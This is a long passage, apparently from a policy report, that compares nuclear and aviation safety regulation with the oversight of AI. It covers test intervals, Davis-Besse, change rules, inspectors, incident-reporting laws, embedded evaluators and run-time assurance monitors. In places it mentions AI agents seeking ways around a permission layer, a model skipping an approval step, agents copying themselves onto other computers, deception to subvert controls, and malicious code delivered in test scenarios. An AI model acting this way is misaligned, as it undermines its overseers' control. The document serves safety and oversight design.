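A pump that develops a hidden fault once every ten years has a fault rate of r = 0.1 per year. With monthly tests, it is unavailable 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 of the time, which is about 0.4%, or 36 hours a year. With yearly tests, it is unavailable 5% of the time, or 18 days a year.

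More frequent testing has a cost if the pump cannot respond to an emergency during the test. A test that lasts for a time d adds d/T to the unavailability. The total, rT/2 + d/T, is smallest when

T = √(2d/r)

For this pump and a four-hour test, the best interval is about 35 days. Tests can also do harm. Staff at Three Mile Island had closed the two emergency water valves for a test, and in 1984 the NRC urged plants to fast-start cold diesel engines less often because it was wearing them out. Many US plants now adjust their own intervals, using an NRC-approved method that accounts for risk.

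The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. If the monthly test misses one fault in ten, and only the 18-month test finds the missed faults, the pump is unavailable for about 1.1% of the time. The missed faults cause two-thirds of that unavailability. Running the monthly test every week would not help much, because it would still miss those faults.

### Davis-Besse

The coolant at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. In the 1990s, coolant began to seep through a crack in one of the nozzles, the tubes that carry the control-rod drives through the lid of the reactor vessel. The water boiled away, and the acid left behind dissolved steel in the lid.

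In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle found a cavity in the lid measuring about 13 by 18 centimetres. The lid's carbon steel is normally 16.5 centimetres thick, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but at the cavity only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding the coolant in. NRC researchers later estimated that the lining might have burst after another two to 13 months of operation.

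Two limits in the licence applied to this leak. The licence allowed no more than one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and none through the metal of the coolant system. The owner's *Root Cause Analysis Report* plots daily estimates of unidentified leakage from June 2000 to February 2002 on a scale that ends at 0.4 gallons a minute. Most were between 0.1 and 0.2, higher than in the plant's early years but far below the one-gallon limit.

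The reactor was therefore within its limit of one gallon a minute while it broke the limit of zero on leakage through cracks. Operators estimated leakage by comparing the water they added with the water in the system, a calculation that can't distinguish a leak through a crack from a leak past a worn valve seal. The one-gallon limit was based on what leak detectors can pick up within a reasonable time, not on the amount of leakage that damages steel.

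Other signs included rust-coloured particles that kept clogging the filters in the containment's radiation monitors, and boric acid that staff had to clean off the air coolers again and again. During refuelling in 2000, staff found reddish deposits flowing out of the openings around the lid, but they did not clean off all the deposits or inspect the metal underneath. In 1990, engineers had proposed larger access openings to make that inspection easier, but managers had repeatedly deferred the work.

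These signs did not worry people enough, partly because they assumed that someone would detect a leaking nozzle before corrosion seriously damaged the lid. The NRC booklet *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains that the industry reached this conclusion when it considered this kind of corrosion in 1993, and that the NRC agreed.

In August 2001, after inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a shutdown on 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, a finding the NRC's chairman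 disputed. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises its findings that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience at other plants, that the owner had not given safety problems proper attention, and that the NRC had not put together information it already had. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of the bare metal. Plant owners also adopted guidelines for investigating a leak rate that rises above its usual level, even if it stays well below the licence limit. Such a rise would have given operators at Davis-Besse a reason to look, although only an inspection could have shown them the cavity.

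### Who may change what

The owner of a US reactor may make some changes without asking the NRC. Under 10 CFR 50.59, it can alter the plant or the procedures described in its safety analysis if the technical specifications stay the same and the change avoids all of the following:

- more than a minimal increase in how often an analysed accident happens, or in its consequences
- more than a minimal increase in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction, or in the consequences
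- a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceeding or altering a design limit that protects a barrier, such as the fuel tubes
- departing from the calculation method used in the safety analysis

The owner records its reasons for each change and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Any other change needs a licence amendment. NRC engineers review the application before the owner makes the change, and people it would affect can ask for a hearing.

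The rule depends on the owner's judgement of what is minimal. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011. It obtained amendments for some related changes but decided that the new design as a whole did not need one. The new generators did the same job in the same space, with more tubes, a different alloy and different internal supports. In January 2012, a tube leaked after less than a year in service. Steam had flowed faster than the manufacturer's computer model predicted, making the tubes vibrate and rub against each other. Edison closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general concluded the next year that agency inspectors had missed an opportunity to question Edison's decision not to seek an amendment for the whole design.

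Aviation regulators also approve changes to a certified design, except for minor ones, which the manufacturer can handle under procedures the regulator accepts. They can require changes to aircraft already in service, too. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which says what owners must do and by when. Flying the aircraft without complying is illegal. The FAA and its European counterpart used such directives in November 2025 to make airlines replace or restore the A320 computers.

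A company that licenses an AI model to thousands of businesses would need the same arrangement. If someone discovers wording that makes the model skip an approval step, every business that uses the model has the problem, and most of them will not find it by themselves.

### Inspectors on site and reports to the regulator

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating plant, usually two or more. A plant must give them an office and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can walk into the control room at night, read the logs and watch a test. They normally move to another site within seven years to avoid growing too close to the people they inspect. The NRC employs them, and ethics rules bar them from owning shares in nuclear utilities.

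Plants must also report their own problems. They must call the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency or departing from the technical specifications under 50.54(x). The deadline is four hours after an unplanned trip of a running reactor, and eight hours after finding a seriously degraded barrier or a condition that could have disabled a safety function. A written report with the cause and corrective action is due within 60 days. Many of these events harm nobody. For example, a plant has to report that both diesel generators were broken even if the grid never failed.

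After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its owner needs the Commission's permission to restart it. The rule on technical specifications in the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the owner to record the cause and explain why its corrective action will prevent a repeat. The owner must carry out the same kind of review if the automatic protection fails to work as required, even if the reactor never reached the limit.

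Davis-Besse had not exceeded a safety limit, so the NRC needed another way to keep it closed. It sent FirstEnergy a letter listing the actions it expected, including getting approval before restart (NRC, 2002). The plant restarted two years later. The NRC kept following up on FirstEnergy's management until 2009, when it says it was satisfied that the company had fixed the organisational problems behind the damage.

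Since 1976, US pilots, controllers and mechanics have also been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. This encourages reports of near misses that would otherwise leave no record.

### Testing an AI system after approval

A developer can use rT/2 to estimate the fraction of time that a model's safeguards are out of service. Suppose a filter against misuse silently stops working four times a year. With a weekly test, it is out of service 3.8% of the time, or 14 days a year. If nine more misuse attempts succeed each day without the filter, as in the earlier example, 126 more succeed each year. An automatic test every hour reduces the outage to two hours a year, in which fewer than one extra attempt would succeed.

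However, software usually breaks because someone changed it or something it depends on, not because it wears out like a pump. The developer should therefore also run the test after every change.

The model needs regular tests as well. Better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable, so Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests of dangerous capabilities every three months, in addition to those triggered by growth in computing power. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends repeatable tests that reveal changes in an agent's behaviour before users encounter them.

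Repeated tests lose some of their value if developers train towards them. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist discussed Anthropic's report on Claude 4 and objected that the company ran the same tests on many versions during training and used the results to steer it, so the released model was almost bound to pass. Nuclear inspectors call a similar problem preconditioning. If a mechanic greases a valve just before its test, the valve will probably open, but the test no longer shows whether it would have opened the day before. Developers can deal with this by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model, and by replacing those tests once anyone has used them to guide training.

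A developer also has to watch for trends, as the operators at Davis-Besse should have done. If the permission layer normally blocks 20 of an agent's actions a day and the envelope allows up to 200 blocked actions, a rise to 60 is still within the limit. But it may mean the agent has started looking for a way around the layer.

### Which AI changes void earlier evidence

AI systems change much faster than reactors. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Between model releases, a company that deploys an agent may rewrite the agent's instructions or add a tool on any working day.

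| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that probably survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | All tests of the model's capabilities and behaviour | Proofs about the permission layer |
| New instructions to the model | Tests of behaviour | Capability tests, if testers had already tried to draw out everything the model can do |
| A new tool, password or network connection | The list of routes to each limited action, and tests that used the old tools | Tests of what the model knows |
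| New code in the permission layer | Proofs and tests of the layer | Capability tests of the model alone |
| New users or a new kind of task | Failure rates measured on the old mix of tasks | Limits that hold for any request |

A model can behave very differently after a small change in version number. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in most runs and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Like San Onofre's replacement steam generators, a new model can connect to the same systems as its predecessor and still behave differently in service.

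Changes to the surrounding software can matter as much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said a better "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A capability score therefore applies to the combination of model and harness that was tested.

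A version of 50.59 for AI could let a company change an agent's instructions without prior approval if the change adds no new route to harm, doesn't alter the limits and passes the same tests as before. New weights would always need a fresh evaluation, because nobody can inspect the weights and judge that the increase in risk is minimal. The developer should compare each version with the last approved one, not with the version just before it. Otherwise many small increases in risk could each pass and add up.

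Frequent retesting is less of a burden for AI developers than for reactor engineers. A developer can rerun a large automated test of an agent within a day, whereas redoing a reactor's safety analysis may take months. But automated tests work only for harms that software can recognise. If people have to judge each result, a developer under pressure will be tempted to call the change minor to avoid retesting.

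Responsibility is also less clear than at a reactor, where one company holds the licence. One company may train the model, another may write the instructions, and a third may supply the tools. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version identified by its date, which at least lets them test a new version before switching. An envelope should specify the version it covers and who has to tell whom about a change.

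### Deadlines for reporting an AI incident

Three US states have laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California's took effect first. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026, and the state's emergency management agency will administer it. The consultancy KPMG describes the Illinois law as based on the other two.

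| Rules | First report | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event | NRC |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent risk, a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| New York | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

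Developers who sign the EU code also send updates until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

Fifteen days may be enough for a state to learn from an incident, but it is too long if the state wants to help contain it. An agent that has copied itself to other companies' computers could do most of its damage in the first few hours.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. KPMG's examples under the state laws are access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Only the last resembles the nuclear rules, which require a failed safeguard to be reported even if it causes no harm. New York's original act went further and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, covered events that merely raised the risk of critical harm, including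 a critical failure of controls. The final act uses California's term, "critical safety incident".

A New York report has to give the date, a short description and why the event qualifies. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, it must also state whether the incident involved a model in internal use. This is useful because a developer's most capable agents often run inside the company for months before release. But the required items do not include the cause or the corrective action, which are the parts of a reactor's 60-day report that help other plants avoid the same failure.

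### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's legislative plan of November 2026 would give an outside body some of the powers that the NRC has over reactors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details of most of them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
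2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators from outside work in every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" stops AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
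5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fourth principle, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A waiting period helps only if someone tests the model during that time and can extend the wait when the results are bad.

The fifth could be a cap on computing power or a capability threshold. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds, with a qualified agency blocking models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. This combination is also the part of the plan closest to an operating envelope, since a regulator would decide in advance what a model may be able to do with a given set of safeguards.

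Amodei wants decisions to block models to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Reactor law has such a process. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, immediately if safety requires it, and the owner can demand a hearing. The NRC had this power at Davis-Besse and had drafted an order, but it still let the plant run for about six more weeks.

### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

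Anthropic adopted the third principle before any law required it. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to having evaluators verify its safety practices and report incidents, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

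METR's access is close to a resident inspector's, but it depends on Anthropic's agreement rather than on federal rules. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR also cannot stop a training run. Resident inspectors do not shut reactors down on their own authority either, but their agency can order a shutdown.

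Gyges also doubts METR's independence, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but not friendships or the hope of a job there. The NRC has its seven-year limit because of such ties, but AI evaluation may be too small a field for a similar rule to help much.

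METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR is allowed to say that redactions happened and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. The NRC also withholds trade secrets and security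 details from its inspection reports, but the regulator, rather than the inspected company, decides what to withhold.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic has promised a proposal on these points by 15 December. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but a plant cannot choose a different regulator or refuse to pay after a bad report.

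### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen's account of the argument, a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but the many businesses that build small custom models could not afford them.

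Nuclear regulation gives this some support. For years the NRC charged every power reactor the same annual fee, and in 2016 it introduced a sliding scale because the flat fee would have been such a heavy burden for small designs. The change also shows that a regulator can reduce the problem without dropping the safety rules. California's law already places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's plan is about frontier models, so most small custom models would probably fall outside both.

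But a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. The November plan partly answers this by giving government the power to block models. But an agency could still come to share the industry's priorities, as the NRC's inspector general thought had happened at Davis-Besse.

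Capability thresholds would answer Sacks better than a rule based on revenue or computing power, because a small company's model would need strong safeguards only if it could do something dangerous. The company would still have to pay to test whether the model could, unless the government ran the tests.

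## How aviation and nuclear regulators bound machine-learning components

Aviation and nuclear regulators have also had to decide how far to trust AI in the aircraft and plants they license. An aircraft maker may want a neural network to recognise a runway in a camera image, and a plant operator may want one to predict when a pump will fail. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace the behaviour of flight software back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data. They can instead pair the network with simpler software that takes over before the network does harm, or restrict the network to conditions that its training data covered.

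### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches an unverified controller and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is near. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method in detail. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.
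2. The monitor reads the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and predicts where the command would take it.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch discards the command and the fallback takes control.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a version called Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could install new control software without having to trust it. The monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so its verification stays valid when someone replaces the controller.

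ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269, turns this into requirements for aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones and offers it as an alternative to assuring all the software during design. The standard divides the trusted part into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Each must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The untrusted part can come from the car industry, even if its source code is unavailable, and designers can upgrade it after certification with few changes to the approval.

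### Switching while recovery is still possible

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule at the moment from the smaller set of states that are safe. For example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it is not safe because it cannot brake in time.

Let A be the set of allowed states, such as every position in front of the wall. Let b(t, x) be the state the machine reaches if it starts in state x and the fallback runs for a time t. The safe set is

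S = { x : b(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }

In words, a state is safe if the fallback could take over there and never break the rule. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and brakes that slow it at a rate a, this means

v² / (2a) ≤ d

With v = 20 metres per second and a = 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 26 metres from the wall, it can still stop in time. But if the monitor checks ten times a second and lets the car continue at the same speed, the car will be 24 metres away at the next check. Even with full braking, it will then hit the wall at 4 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to test the state that the command leads to and start braking at 26 metres.

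A machine that starts in S stays in S, because the switch either approves a command that leads to another state in S or applies the fallback, which by definition keeps the machine in S. This holds for every command the controller could propose, including a malicious one.

The proof is only as reliable as the model of the machine. On an icy road that halves its braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop. Engineers can add a buffer, or they can calculate all the states the machine could reach under the worst disturbances they consider credible and require every one of those states to be safe. A larger buffer makes the fallback interrupt more often when there is no danger.

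A computer cannot simulate the fallback forever, so it usually predicts a limited period and checks that the path ends in a state engineers already know to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Such checks also allow the use of an unverified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks on its output during operation. If a new recovery plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

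Some systems adjust an unsafe command to the closest safe one instead of replacing it entirely, which avoids a larger correction than necessary. The A320's load limit works similarly, since a pilot who demands more than 2.5 g still gets 2.5 g.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. A fighter pilot can black out in a tight turn, or lose track of height while concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into the ground.

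The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The F-16 has only this one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots trusted it because it resembles what they learn in training.

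The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. It also stays inactive if equipment it depends on has failed. A reactor can trip when its protection loses power because a needless trip is safe, but an automatic recovery based on faulty navigation data could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it towards the ground. A system should therefore default to its fallback after a failure only if the fallback is safe whenever it might start.

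To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at different speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground, and used the results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system is not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

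In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The totals may date from different years, and neither page gives a recent date. Counting a save takes some judgement about what would have happened without the system, although there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is still expanding and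 upgrading the system.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/p rule, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one pull-up in 560 fails, if the tests represented real flying. That bound is far weaker than one in a billion, but the system acts only when the aircraft would otherwise probably crash, so it can save most of the pilots who need it even with a failure rate that would be unacceptable in the flight controls.

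### Verifying the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known attempt to verify a neural network itself involved collision-avoidance software. Older airliner systems followed rules that engineers wrote for particular scenarios. Their successor, ACAS X, uses tables that a computer calculates in advance by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* cites it as an existing use of machine learning in aviation. The tables for ACAS Xu, the drone version, took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained prototype neural networks to imitate them in less than three megabytes.

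There were 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height (nine values). The inputs to each network were the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scored five options, which were "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

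Every network had six hidden layers of 50 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it is effectively either on or off. For any given combination of on and off units, the rest of the network is linear algebra, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a program called Reluplex, which rules out large groups of combinations without examining each one.

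Reluplex checked ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. It proved this for all 42 networks tested. Another was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found inputs that violated this in 35 of 36 networks. It also found a network that could change its advice unnecessarily when the aircraft were well separated in height. Some checks timed out without a result.

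These properties concern a single piece of advice, but preventing a collision takes a sequence of decisions, so researchers later combined the networks with models of how aircraft move. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed using the networks where verification shows that they agree with the original tables, and keeping part of the tables for use elsewhere. This resembles run-time assurance, with the tables as the fallback.

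The ACAS Xu networks are now mainly a benchmark, and modern programs settle most of the original questions in seconds or minutes. By 2025, the field's annual competition had included image classifiers with more than 100 million weights. For networks of that size, the programs usually check whether small changes to one given picture could change the network's answer, so each result covers only images very close to the original. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research from 2021 to 2024, concludes that assurance and certification still need significant advances before safety-critical aircraft systems can use machine learning safely.

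### Frozen models and declared domains in aviation

Regulators also need a way to approve networks that nobody can fully verify. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sorts AI by its relationship to the people using it. At Level 0, AI processes information with no link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it can make decisions or act under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates automatically, with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA expects more evidence when the risk is higher and when people rely more on the system.

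EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. As a step towards future rules, EASA also released draft technical guidance in June 2026 that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

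Under EASA's approach, an applicant must show that the AI performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, and monitor it after deployment for worsening performance and changes in its data. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. It also suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Under this principle, a program that drafts maintenance instructions would need less evidence if an engineer verified every instruction, but not if the engineer checked only one in ten.

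The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a set of certification rules. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which adapts while it operates, and calls for different assurance methods for each. If a model is frozen, the aircraft runs the same version that engineers tested. An AI agent with fixed weights doesn't fit neatly into either category if it keeps a memory of earlier tasks. Its developer would have to either freeze the memory too or show that nothing the agent might store could take it outside its limits.

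The FAA also wants people to treat AI as a tool, not a colleague. It says AI should not be called a copilot, for example, because that could obscure who is responsible. Responsibility stays with the designer unless the law assigns it to someone else. In its roadmap, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and learning from them.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on a process standard for products that contain AI, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Kaakai and colleagues, who describe part of the thinking behind it, distinguish a trained model from the "machine-learning constituent", which also includes the ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In their take-off example, the model covers only airports at or above sea level, but the constituent must also handle lower ones. The surrounding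 software therefore has to detect inputs for lower airports, keep the model from processing them, and respond in some other way.

A range check cannot catch every bad input. Suppose a sensor reports an altitude of 3,000 metres and a program reads it as 3,000 feet. That value is inside the model's domain, but the aircraft is at about 9,800 feet. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "inliers" and warn that they are hard to distinguish from valid data. Comparing the reading with a second source would help, as it might have on Lufthansa 1829.

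The developer also has to show that its evidence covers the whole domain. EASA's guidance requires proof that no critical gaps exist, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026). If engineers divide each of five parameters into ten ranges, they get 100,000 combinations, which they can test. With 20 parameters, they get 10²⁰ combinations, and testing each one once would take about three million years at a million tests a second. Engineers therefore have to argue that many of these combinations are impossible or behave alike.

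Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. Run-time assurance is less strict, because it accepts an opaque controller as long as the monitor can bound it. This seems reasonable when the hazard depends on something the monitor measures well, such as height above the ground. But if an opaque system gives bad advice that the monitor has no rule for, investigators may be unable to establish the cause or tell other airlines how to avoid the same failure.

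### AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have moved more cautiously. In its 2023 strategic plan, the NRC set out levels of autonomy, from AI that gives people insights to AI that operates a plant without human intervention. Plants have so far mostly used AI near the lower end. In late 2024, for example, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced an AI system to help staff search technical documents.

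In September 2024 the NRC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to start from established nuclear safety and security practice, since there are few nuclear standards specific to AI. They assess each use of AI mainly by the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy. They also advise developers to design the wider system to cope with an AI failure, define people's roles clearly, and manage the AI throughout its life, including changes in its data. The paper is guidance and does not set numerical limits.

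A month later the NRC published a review, commissioned from the Southwest Research Institute, of its own guidance. The review found gaps where the guidance implies that a person will carry out an action, and where instructions for periodic testing do not cover AI. The second gap matters for a model that changes between tests, because the plant would need a reference to tell whether the model's predictions had worsened.

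A plant's protection system already resembles run-time assurance. The control system runs the reactor, the trip channels monitor it, and dropping the control rods is the fallback. A plant could therefore use a neural network to adjust coolant pressure and keep conventional equipment for the trip. But the network would still need to control pressure fairly well. Suppose the pressure reaches the trip setting once every two years under the old controller and ten times a year under the network. If the protection fails once in 100,000 demands, the plant would be left unprotected when it needed a trip about once in 10,000 years instead of once in 200,000. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

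### What an AI agent lacks

These methods work best when engineers can describe the relevant state with a few numbers, predict how it will change and fall back on something they trust. An AI agent satisfies these conditions only in part:

| Needed | F-16 ground avoidance | ACAS Xu networks | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | Position, speed and attitude, with a terrain map | Five inputs to each network | Files, accounts, web pages and what other people know |
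| Known dynamics | The physics of flight | The motion of two aircraft | Known for some commands, but not for people's reactions |
| Trusted fallback | Wings level and a 5 g pull | The original tables, in the hybrid design | Depends on the task; some actions cannot be reversed |

The small state is probably the hardest of these to replace. The proof for run-time assurance holds for any command, so in principle it covers an agent that is trying to cause harm. But it covers only effects in the monitor's model, so, like a proof about the permission layer, it does not cover a route to harm that nobody listed.

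Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, behaviour regular enough to test, and a well-defined setting, and that these assumptions no longer hold for increasingly autonomous AI. Their example is emergency braking, which has to act faster than a person can. An agent can usually wait longer than a car, so a human fallback remains possible for slow tasks. The open setting is harder to fix, because an agent on the web encounters pages that did not exist during testing.

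Researchers are trying to extend run-time checks beyond immediate physical dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing work focuses mainly on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead checks whether a high-level command would leave a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. An AI agent's instructions are more like these commands than like steering movements. But checkpoints and budgets are still things that someone can specify in advance.

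A developer can build the missing conditions into a narrow task. For the agent that maintains customer records, the rule might be that no record is permanently lost, and the fallback is to restore a backup. If staff can restore 10,000 records in a day, the safe set contains the states in which a working backup exists and the agent has deleted no more than 10,000 records since that backup was made. A command that overwrites the backup takes the system out of the safe set, just as another tenth of a second did for the car. A monitor that only counts deletions would allow this command because it deletes no customer records, so the monitor has to protect the backup as carefully as the records.

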